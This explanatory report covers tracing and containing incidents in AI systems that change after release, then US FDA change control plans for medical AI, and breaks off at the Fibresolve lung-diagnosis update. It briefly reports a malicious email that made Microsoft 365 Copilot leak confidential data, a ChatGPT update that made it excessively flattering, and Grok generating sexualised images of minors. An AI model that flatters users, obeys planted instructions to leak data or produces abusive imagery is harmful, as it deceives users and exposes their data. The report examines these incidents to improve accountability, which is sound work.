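# Tracing and containing incidents in AI systems that change after release

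## What can change in a released AI system, and what it means to trace an incident

AI systems keep changing after release. Developers retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, swap the tools it can use and replace the software that runs it, often without renaming the product. An incident is an event in which such a system causes harm, or behaves in a way that could have caused it. Afterwards, someone has to work out which version of the system was running, whether a recent change caused the incident, how to stop the harm and who is responsible.

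In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. The chain rents access to the chatbot's language model from a developer and buys a web search tool from another supplier. On Monday the chain shortens the chatbot's instructions. On Tuesday a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot says yes. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and on Wednesday she goes to hospital. By Thursday the developer has replaced the model, the chain has rewritten the instructions again, and the search supplier has changed its index. On Friday an investigator enters the customer's exact question and gets a correct warning.

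### The parts of a configuration

The configuration behind Tuesday's answer is the full set of parts that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a hosted service reassembles these parts for each request, and that providers update them on separate schedules. Control over the parts is usually divided as follows.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
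|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine its outputs | Model developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | The company building on the model; sometimes the developer adds its own |
| Tools and retrieved documents | Search results, databases and other outside material | Tool supplier for the content, the company for the choice of tool |
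| Settings | For example, how much randomness to allow in the output | The company, within limits that the developer sets |
| Safety filters | Block certain questions or answers | Developer, company or both |
| Conversation and memory | What the user has written, now and earlier | User; the company decides what to keep |
| Serving software and hardware | Run the model and share it among many users | Developer or a hosting firm |

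In the pharmacy case, nobody can see the whole column. The chain can read its own prompt but not the weights, and the developer may never see the search supplier's index. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that the usual methods of version control assume authority over the model, which a customer of a hosted model, such as the chain, does not have. It also cites research on "negative flips", cases in which a newer model does better on average but worse on particular tasks. A new model could therefore improve on medical questions overall and still make more mistakes about warfarin.

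Rules for AI tend to apply to a model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) argue in *Silent Updates* that many changes after release affect prompts, filters, search and the routing of requests instead. Monday's edit was this kind of change.

### Why a name does not identify what ran

The chain's contract probably names the model it rents, but that name may refer to many models. Abraham and Bucknall traced one such name, "deepseek-chat". The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name available from May 2024 while it changed the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine developers they examined, seven also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which snapshot (a stored, fixed copy of a model) the chatbot used.

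Some developers sell access under dated names, which customers take to be fixed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis tested this by repeatedly sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names. They collected 69,600 values of a field in which OpenAI reports the technical set-up that handled each request. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different values, the most common of which accounted for only 18.8% of requests. Another dated name returned 163 different values. The results show that a dated name does not fix the full configuration. They do not show that the weights changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field records, and a new value could reflect different hardware running the same weights.

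Such changes mostly have ordinary reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions faster software, new hardware and fixes for newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards. Its method uses the probabilities that some services return with each word, and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. An outsider using this method could have noticed that the pharmacy's model changed on Wednesday night, but detecting the change would not by itself explain Tuesday's answer.

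Users can also get different systems under the same name on the same day. A global change reaches every user, while a local change reaches only some, such as one hospital, one country, one account, or the randomly chosen few per cent who receive a change before everyone else in a staged rollout. The system can also differ by host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations also changes locally, in a sense, because its memory gives each user a slightly different system. An investigator therefore needs the configuration that served the affected user at the exact time of the incident, which may differ from the version in general release.

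### Changed systems, drift and learning

Performance can also fall in an unchanged system because its users or their questions have changed, which is called drift. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines data drift in its glossary as a change over time in the distribution of inputs that a deployed model receives. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring medical AI lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure as typical sources.

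*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of drift. In covariate shift, only the population changes, as when a glucose monitor developed on younger, obese men is used by older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Both could affect the pharmacy's chatbot. If more elderly customers start using it, questions about warfarin become more common, and a rare error in answering them becomes frequent. If doctors revise their advice on a drug, an answer that was correct last year can become dangerous. Writers on language models often use "drift" for changes made by the provider as well. The narrower medical sense is more useful to an investigator because the two kinds of change need different remedies. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier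 version, can undo a provider's bad edit but does nothing about a new population of users.

How the model learns matters too. A locked model stays fixed until someone replaces it. A continually learning model, in the FDA's definition, has a defined process for changing its behaviour as it takes in new data. The pharmacy's model is locked, so its developer can name the night on which the weights changed. If a model updates itself in small steps, there may be no such night, and the investigator has to choose which earlier state to compare with. (For medical devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance.)

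### The counterfactual test

Attribution means establishing which component or change produced an incident. The counterfactual test is whether the incident would have occurred, or been as likely, without that component or change. In the pharmacy case, the obvious candidate is Monday's edit. The investigator would first run a replay, putting the customer's question to Tuesday's configuration again. Then she would restore the longer instructions, keep the weights, search results and settings as they were on Tuesday, and ask the question once more. This second test is an ablation, which means removing one component or change and testing again.

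One run of each would settle very little, since the same configuration can give different answers to the same question. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly when high and concentrates it on the token with the top score when low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.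 Given the same message each time, the system denies the request about once in fifty runs. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a single draw can change everything after it, including which tools the system uses and what it does with them.

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers at this setting. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, and computer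 arithmetic rounds a little differently in each order. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in production services and in code generation. Special software can prevent it. With that software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical, though in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. The pharmacy chain can't choose to use this software because it doesn't run the server.

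So the counterfactual question has a probability for an answer. Suppose that 1,000 replays of Tuesday's configuration give 30 dangerous answers, and 1,000 with Monday's edit undone give 10. Write *p*₁ = 0.03 for the rate with the edit and *p*₀ = 0.01 for the rate without it. The edit tripled the risk. Whether it caused this customer's answer is less certain, because the old instructions also failed one time in a hundred. The share of dangerous answers that would not have occurred without the edit is at least

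(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 2/3

and it is higher if the edit also prevented some failures that the old instructions would have let through. On these numbers the edit is the probable cause, at odds of two to one or better.

The investigator needs enough replays to tell the two versions apart. With 100 replays of each, she would expect three dangerous answers from one version and one from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the true rate were one in 10,000, even a thousand replays would most likely show no dangerous answers. She also has to decide what "without the change" means, since the chain could have gone back to the old instructions or written better ones, and the two comparisons may give different results. Several changes may also do harm only in combination. Undoing any one of them would then make the problem disappear, so each would look like the only cause.

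### The records the test needs

An incident can be replayed only if the necessary records were kept. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator should be able to obtain: the complete inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software, with timestamps; the exact version of the model and the system; settings such as the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws); a log of what changed in each new version; and the version and state of every tool. Hydari and Iqbal would also record each retry and each decision by a safety filter. They stress that a second run against a live database or search engine is a different experiment, so the log must include what the tool returned at the time.

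Investigators can use some of these records to answer questions without any replay. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Princeton University, notes that logs can expose factors outside the model, such as unclear instructions or an unavailable tool. If the pharmacy's log shows that the search tool returned a page recommending ibuprofen to everyone with back pain, the investigator has a second possible cause within minutes.

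Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These agreements protect privacy but can leave an investigator with no text to replay.

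### Cause, containment, repair and responsibility

Finding the cause is one of four tasks that follow an incident, and people often treat success at one as success at another.

Containment, or stopping the harm, does not require knowing the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response to an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began returning to the previous model on Monday. On Friday it was still working to fully understand what had gone wrong. Acting before finding the cause makes sense when people are at risk. But a rollback removes every change in the update, good and bad, so its success shows only that the fault lay somewhere in the update.

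Revalidation means testing whether the repaired system now meets its requirements. The pharmacy's new instructions might stop the advice about ibuprofen but not similar advice about aspirin, or make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about cough syrup. Outsiders can seldom check whether a repair worked. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data, and Microsoft patched the flaw. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories don't explain how or why the attack worked, and that judging the patch's adequacy would require detailed logs and documentation of the defences before and after the patch.

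Responsibility depends on law, contract and who could reasonably have prevented the harm. If Monday's edit was the cause, the chain wrote it, but the developer may share responsibility if it advertised the model as safe for drug questions without special instructions. If the fault was in the search index, the chain may still owe the customer compensation, because it chose the tool and put the chatbot in front of her. Babic and colleagues found the questions of cause and responsibility mixed together in US reports on medical AI. They distinguish a death while using a device from a death due to the device, and both from a death due to the device's AI. One company filed a missed heart diagnosis as an injury and then traced it to a human analyst's mistake. Of the 943 reports they studied, 32% lacked the date of the event and none gave its location, which makes it harder to find causes and assign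 responsibility.

### How a repair can destroy the evidence

The pharmacy's trouble begins on Wednesday afternoon, when an employee replaces the text of the system prompt with a ban on advice about drug combinations. The change is sensible, but the editor keeps no earlier versions. That night the developer's scheduled update replaces the model's weights but keeps its name. On Thursday the search supplier, alerted by the chain, deletes the page about back pain.

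Friday's correct answer is consistent with every explanation of Tuesday's fault. The new prompt, the new weights or the missing page may have fixed it, or Tuesday's answer may have been a rare output that would probably not have recurred anyway. Three parts, each with an old and a new state, make eight possible configurations. With saved copies, the investigator could run each configuration a thousand times and compare the fault rates. Without them, she can run only Friday's configuration, not the one in use when the harm occurred.

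The employee could have copied the old prompt into a file in a few seconds before overwriting it, so making the system safe did not require losing that evidence. The other evidence is harder to secure, because the old weights are available only if the developer kept a snapshot, and the page that the search tool returned on Tuesday has to come from the chain's own logs.

Investigators have faced the same problem in real cases. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that it was still unclear which version of the model had produced the images and which version xAI had later deployed as the fix.

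## The US plan for pre-approved changes to medical AI

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer cannot change its product as freely as the pharmacy chain changed its chatbot. It usually needs the FDA's permission to put the device on the market, and again to make a significant change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is an exception for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without another review, as long as it follows the tests and procedures in the plan.

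### Why significant changes need a new submission

Devices that need FDA review reach the market by three main routes. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices, and the manufacturer has to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate and pose a low or moderate risk.

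A 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, which, with some exceptions, needs a supplement to its original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model to make it more accurate will often cross either threshold.

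Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 53,315 supplements filed for the 1,678 devices of all kinds that the FDA had approved by the PMA route up to the end of 2024, or about 32 per device (their text has 3,177, apparently through a misplaced decimal point). The consultancy Innolitics found that AI devices took a median of 142 days to clear in 2025. At that pace, a manufacturer that wanted to retrain its model every three months would have a new version ready before the FDA had ruled on the last one.

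A manufacturer can avoid all this by leaving the model unchanged, so rules that protect patients from untested changes can also leave them with an outdated model. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the data the model gathers in the meantime goes unused, and that performance often falls when a device is used in conditions unlike those in its training data.

### From a discussion paper to section 515C

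The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a discussion paper in April 2019 and discussed it again in an action plan in January 2021. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a premarket approval (PMA) supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA may also set conditions, such as labelling, performance requirements for the changed versions, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

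Section 515C applies to every type of device, as officials stressed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. The FDA published draft guidance for devices in general in August 2024, described in *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* by RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation. The agency issued separate guidance for AI devices, first as a draft in April 2023 and then in final form in December 2024. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) found the final text close to the draft, with some added detail and "AI" in place of "machine learning" throughout.

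The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. According to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December 2024 text had taken its definition of AI from one of President Biden's executive orders and had cited his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights when discussing which patient characteristics to consider. The mechanism appears unchanged. The FDA's page for the August version describes the same three-part plan and routes to market, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, mentions the decision flowchart and example scenarios that were also in the December text.

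The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. Manufacturers do not have to propose a plan. If the FDA and a manufacturer cannot agree on one, the agency may authorise the device without one. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it or risk breaking the law.

### The three parts of a plan

The Description of Modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For example, a manufacturer may plan to improve the device's accuracy by retraining it on more data of the same type, or to let it accept new inputs, such as scans from another make of scanner or the patient's age. Some changes in use can also qualify, such as authorisation for a particular subgroup of the original patients once the manufacturer has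 enough data on them. The description should state whether software or a person will implement each change, how often to expect updates, and whether they will reach every device or only some. If a change is for one hospital, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions call for it.

The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four parts.

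*Data management* covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new data, and how it will establish the right answer for each case. The developers should not have access to the test data while they build the model, because a model that has seen the test cases will do better on them than on new patients. Test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The FDA also asks about test sets that a manufacturer plans to use more than once. Developers learn something about the cases in each round of testing, and if they keep the versions that score well, those versions may have done so partly by chance.

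*Retraining* covers which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift. A manufacturer that intends to change the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, should explain why.

*Performance evaluation* covers the test design, the statistics and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must reach. The manufacturer fixes these in advance, so it cannot choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. It should test the whole device, including any hardware the software controls, and check that a gain on one measure has not caused an unacceptable loss on another. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of real cases the device detects, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. A manufacturer can usually raise one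 by lowering the other.

*Update procedures* cover how a new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them about it, how the label will change and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. They should also address how the update affects existing users.

A plan that covers several changes can include a table showing reviewers which data, training method and test belong to each change.

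In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each have only one of the changes, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The FDA also recommends testing the changes together, since an assessment on paper could easily miss harm that arises only from the combination.

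The FDA recommends that its published summary of a device include the planned changes, the test methods, the required results and how users will learn about updates, though manufacturers may withhold trade secrets.

### The patient monitor

The FDA illustrates the policy with several hypothetical devices. One is intensive care software that receives signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor. An AI model checks these signals for patterns that occur as a patient becomes unstable. When it detects one, an alarm alerts the staff.

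The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows it to release a version retrained on more data if that version has significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The margin is the largest loss of sensitivity that still counts as no worse. The manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and runs the planned tests, and the new version meets both criteria. The manufacturer can then update the label, inform users, record the change in its own files and release the new version without a new submission.

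In another scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model to raise its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms do not change, but the manufacturer notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The FDA would require a new submission because the plan did not list this use or include a method for testing it.

The second model performs as well as the one it would replace on the plan's own measures. But those measures cover only whether the alarm sounds when a patient becomes unstable, not how far ahead the warnings come or how often the predicted crisis never happens. A doctor who trusted a prediction might also start treating a patient who was still well, a risk the original device did not create.

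In its slides for the webinar, the FDA makes the same distinction for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The manufacturer may retrain the model to work faster, for example by 20%, if sensitivity and specificity do not fall. It must make a new submission for a version used with a different dosing regimen of the drug.

### Why each version faces two comparisons

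The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both its original version and its last modified version. Either comparison alone would miss some failures, as invented numbers for the patient monitor show.

Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes of instability and the margin is 10 percentage points. The manufacturer releases five updates, each of which lowers the detection rate by 3 points.

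| Version | Sensitivity | Loss against the last version | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 87% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 84% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Update 3 | 81% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Update 4 | 78% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Update 5 | 75% | 3 points | 15 points |

If the manufacturer compared each update only with its predecessor, all five would pass. The monitor would end up missing one episode in four, where it used to miss one in ten. The comparison with the original stops update 4, which has lost 12 points. In general, write *s*₀ for the original's sensitivity and *s*ₖ for that of update *k*. The total loss is the sum of the separate losses:

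*s*₀ − *s*ₖ = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + … + (*s*ₖ₋₁ − *s*ₖ)

With a margin of *m* at each step and no other check, *k* updates could together lose almost *k* × *m*.

The comparison with the last version catches a different failure. Suppose update 1 raises sensitivity from 90% to 96%, and update 2 lowers it to 85%. Update 2 is only 5 points below the original, so it passes the comparison with the original. But it is 11 points below update 1, which hospitals are now using and their staff may have come to rely on.

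The table uses exact sensitivities, but in practice the manufacturer can only estimate sensitivity from a limited number of patients. In the FDA's example, the result has to be "statistically within" the margin. A common check is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss and require the whole interval to be below the margin. If the original detects 90 of 100 episodes and update 1 detects 87 of another 100, the estimated loss is 3 points, but the interval runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 12. Update 1 fails because the test is too small to rule out a loss of more than 10 points. With 200 episodes for each version and the same rates, the interval ends at a loss of about 9 points and the update passes. Update 3, which has lost 9 points, would need about 9,400 episodes for each version to pass, so a test of ordinary size would probably stop the decline one update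 earlier than the table suggests. Running both versions on the same recordings usually reduces the number needed.

When a manufacturer uses a competitor's device with a PCCP as its predicate, Section 515C likewise requires it to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, a series of small losses in one company's device could lower the standard for another company's.

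### Failed tests, departures and automatic updates

If a new version misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and leave the change out. The FDA allows a new test if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. A faulty cable that corrupted the test recordings might be such a cause. The exception is reasonable, but a manufacturer could abuse it by looking for outside causes only when a version fails. A poor version with a 5% chance of passing by luck has almost a 10% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

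The FDA treats it as a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan, for instance by not managing data as promised or by releasing a version that missed the plan's criteria. Deciding not to make a planned change, or seeking separate permission for it, is not a deviation. In most cases, a significant change outside the plan needs a new submission before release. If the manufacturer releases the change without one, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, which makes it illegal to ship between states, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

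Amending the plan generally requires a new submission too. FDA officials said in the agency's webinar that a plan is tied to the version of the device it was authorised with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again for the changed device.

The same framework covers models that update themselves. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes based on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what an automatic update may do, but it has not specified what those boundaries should be. It also advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. For the patient monitor, a boundary might be a minimum sensitivity that a new version must meet before the software may install it. However, someone has to establish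 the right answers for new test cases before the software can check itself against them, and in medicine that often means waiting for doctors to review the cases.

### What the guidance provides for incidents

The guidance is mainly about preventing bad updates, but parts of it are relevant to finding out which update did harm. Some of these parts are legal duties, but many are questions in an appendix that manufacturers may consider when they write their plans. The FDA says these questions may not all apply to every device.

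| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A new device identifier for a new version or model | Legal duty, if the device's label must carry an identifier |
| A record of each change in the manufacturer's quality system | Legal duty |
| Tracking adverse events separately for each update | Question to consider |
| Showing the version when a user reviews the device's outputs | Question to consider |
| A strategy for more adverse events than under earlier versions | Question to consider |
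| Tracking wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events | Question to consider |
| Criteria or a plan for rollback | Question to consider |
| Running earlier patients' data through the updated model | Question to consider |

The device identifier is a code on the label. If a hospital includes it in an incident report, the investigator can use it to find the version, even when the report lacks a date. Showing the version beside each result would be even more useful, because a doctor's screenshot or printout would then preserve it. But a manufacturer could receive authorisation without doing this if the FDA accepted the rest of its plan.

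Rollback is also optional. A manufacturer that has not decided in advance when to return to an earlier version will have to decide during an incident, when patients are at risk and the cause may still be unknown. Tracking adverse events by update would also help with that decision, because if the total rises after a new release, the manufacturer could check whether the reports come from the hospitals that installed it.

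Running earlier patients' data through a new model is like replaying their cases with only the model changed. If the old version missed a patient's decline and the new one detects it, the manufacturer has evidence that the update affects such cases. The FDA asks about rerunning data from earlier use only where those data are still available. It also asks whether the manufacturer would tell users about clinically meaningful differences in the results, since some patients might need a new diagnosis.

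The two comparisons may also help investigators, though the FDA does not mention this, because they give the manufacturer a practical reason to keep snapshots of old versions. The manufacturer has to be able to run the original to compare an update with it on new test data. The quality rules that the FDA cites also require manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device and at least two years after its release. A revision due to take effect in February 2026 replaced most of those rules with an international standard that the FDA considers substantially similar.

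A PCCP contains only changes that would otherwise need a submission, so it is not a complete history of a device. Manufacturers record smaller changes, such as many bug fixes, in their quality records or, for PMA devices, in periodic reports to the FDA. An investigator who looked only at changes under the plan could miss a minor edit that contributed to an incident.

### How many devices have a plan, and comparable schemes elsewhere

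Few manufacturers use the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. For 2025, Innolitics counts 30 among 295 (10%). Together the counts give 58 plans over the two years, but they may rest on different lists, so they are weak evidence of a decline. Carvalho and colleagues give a total of only 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 28 in that year alone. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use plans, which they called a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, May 2026).

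A manufacturer may also have a plan but not have used it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one use of a plan, to update the lung diagnosis system Fibresolve.

Some medical software needs no plan because the FDA does not enforce its device rules against it. The agency widened this group in 2026 with a new policy on software that supports doctors' decisions. According to the National Law Review, the FDA would not enforce those rules against a program that recommends one specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, if the program meets the other criteria. Its developer could retrain it without a submission, and so without the comparisons that a PCCP requires.

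Other countries have adopted similar ideas. In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published five joint principles for these plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, meaning it describes specific changes within the device's intended use. It should also be based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users and cover the whole life of the product. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the three regulators expect planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles create no legal duties, but they follow the US guidance closely enough that a manufacturer could probably base its plans for all three countries on the same tests. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that a wider group, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, completed a document in 2026 on how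 agencies can introduce such plans.

Japan's scheme, which began in September 2020, is older than section 515C. It is called IDATEN, short for Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice. The authorities confirm a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and the manufacturer later files a notice of a planned change instead of applying for a new approval. In the US, the manufacturer normally documents the change in its own quality system. The EU has a comparable provision in its AI Act and has proposed another for its medical device rules.

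### The limit to foreseeable changes

A PCCP can contain only changes the manufacturer foresaw when it applied. In discussing the EU's proposal, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate their changes at that stage. A year after authorisation, a better type of model may appear or a new disease may spread. If an improvement falls outside the plan, patients have to wait for it, and some may come to harm in the meantime. The low number of plans gives the objection some support, though manufacturers may also decline to write one because they rarely retrain their models.

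One argument for the limit is that the FDA reviews a plan before the change exists. It has the manufacturer's promise to test the change instead of evidence about a finished one, so it has to judge whether the test would catch a bad version. It can do this for the patient monitor's false alarms because it knows which errors to look for. For an unspecified improvement, it would have to trust the manufacturer to choose both the change and the test. A short list of specific changes, each with its own test results, also gives an investigator fewer possible causes to examine after an incident.

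How restrictive the limit is depends partly on the tests. The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. The monitor's manufacturer might not know which new data will reduce false alarms, but it can still commit to a false alarm rate and a minimum sensitivity in each important group of patients. Many ways of retraining the model could then fit within one plan. A new use, such as predicting instability, needs new measures, and it seems right for the FDA to see those before patients depend on the new use.

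An urgent repair may fall outside the plan. If the monitor turned out to miss a condition that nobody had thought to test for, the repair might be a significant change that needs its own submission. Rolling back to an older version could protect patients during the review, provided that version did not have the same fault.

Generative AI makes it harder to specify the tests, because a device that writes free text can make kinds of errors that no one listed in advance. Using such plans for general-purpose chatbots would raise the same difficulty. The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In a discussion paper issued in August 2026, it asked for views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.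 In October, US and UK officials were still discussing what framework would be suitable, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

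## A lung diagnosis system updated under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Its manufacturer, Imvaria of Berkeley, California, developed a second version under a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) compared it with the first version on the same 300 patients.

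IPF is one of more than 200 diseases that inflame or scar the lung tissue, and doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to identify it. Patients wrongly diagnosed with IPF may go without the drug that would cure their actual disease, and those whose IPF goes unrecognised may start treatment late or have an unnecessary biopsy. Fibresolve analyses a chest CT scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", which does not rule out the disease.

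### Version 1 and the FDA's doubts

The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 by the De Novo route. The main evidence came from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues (2024) drew these patients from two US centres for *A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively*. Specialists had already given each patient a final diagnosis, using surgical tissue from 284 of them, though they had to label 54 cases "unclassifiable". Version 1 flagged 34 of the 83 patients with IPF. A panel of five experts, who saw the scans and medical records but no biopsy results, identified 11. Version 1 also wrongly flagged 29 of the 217 patients with other diagnoses, while the panel wrongly identified 8 as having IPF.

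In its published review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA disagreed with how the company had set up the test. The company compared the device's sensitivity with that of the panel, which seldom diagnosed IPF because it followed strict criteria, but specificity only had to exceed 80%. Each measure therefore had the easier of two possible standards. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern scanners. The FDA concluded that the device offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after release.

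### The plan in the FDA's records

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that Imvaria applied to add the change plan on 30 June 2025 and received clearance on 7 November. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA authorised the plan together with the original device, but the agency's 2024 review does not mention one. A significant change released before the November clearance would have needed its own submission.

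The FDA's public summary of the plan (2025) lists three kinds of permitted change: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. It names age, sex and lung function tests as possible inputs, so Imvaria had foreseen the change it later made. For every change, the company must compare the new version with the previous one and apply the statistical standards of the original clearance. In the 2026 study, these standards included a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

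The summary omits the non-inferiority margin, the test data and any conditions for rollback. A hospital can find the margin only in the 2026 paper. The only comparison the summary mentions is with the "prior version". For version 2, that is the original, but if version 3 is compared only with version 2, it could add a second small loss in performance to the first.

### What version 2 adds

Version 1 is a convolutional neural network, which builds up its assessment of a scan from small local patterns. Version 2 combines that network with a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The transformer also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Imvaria trained the transformer on the same patients as version 1, none of whom were among the 300 in the test. If a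 patient's record lacks any of those three facts, the system uses version 1's model alone.

The update therefore changed both the type of model and the information it receives. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues attribute the better results to the patient data, but they did not test a transformer that used only the scan. They explain that measuring each variable's contribution separately would have required models beyond the two versions in the plan. Without such a test, nobody can tell which part of the update helped, or which part to remove if the update later causes harm.

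### The results in patients

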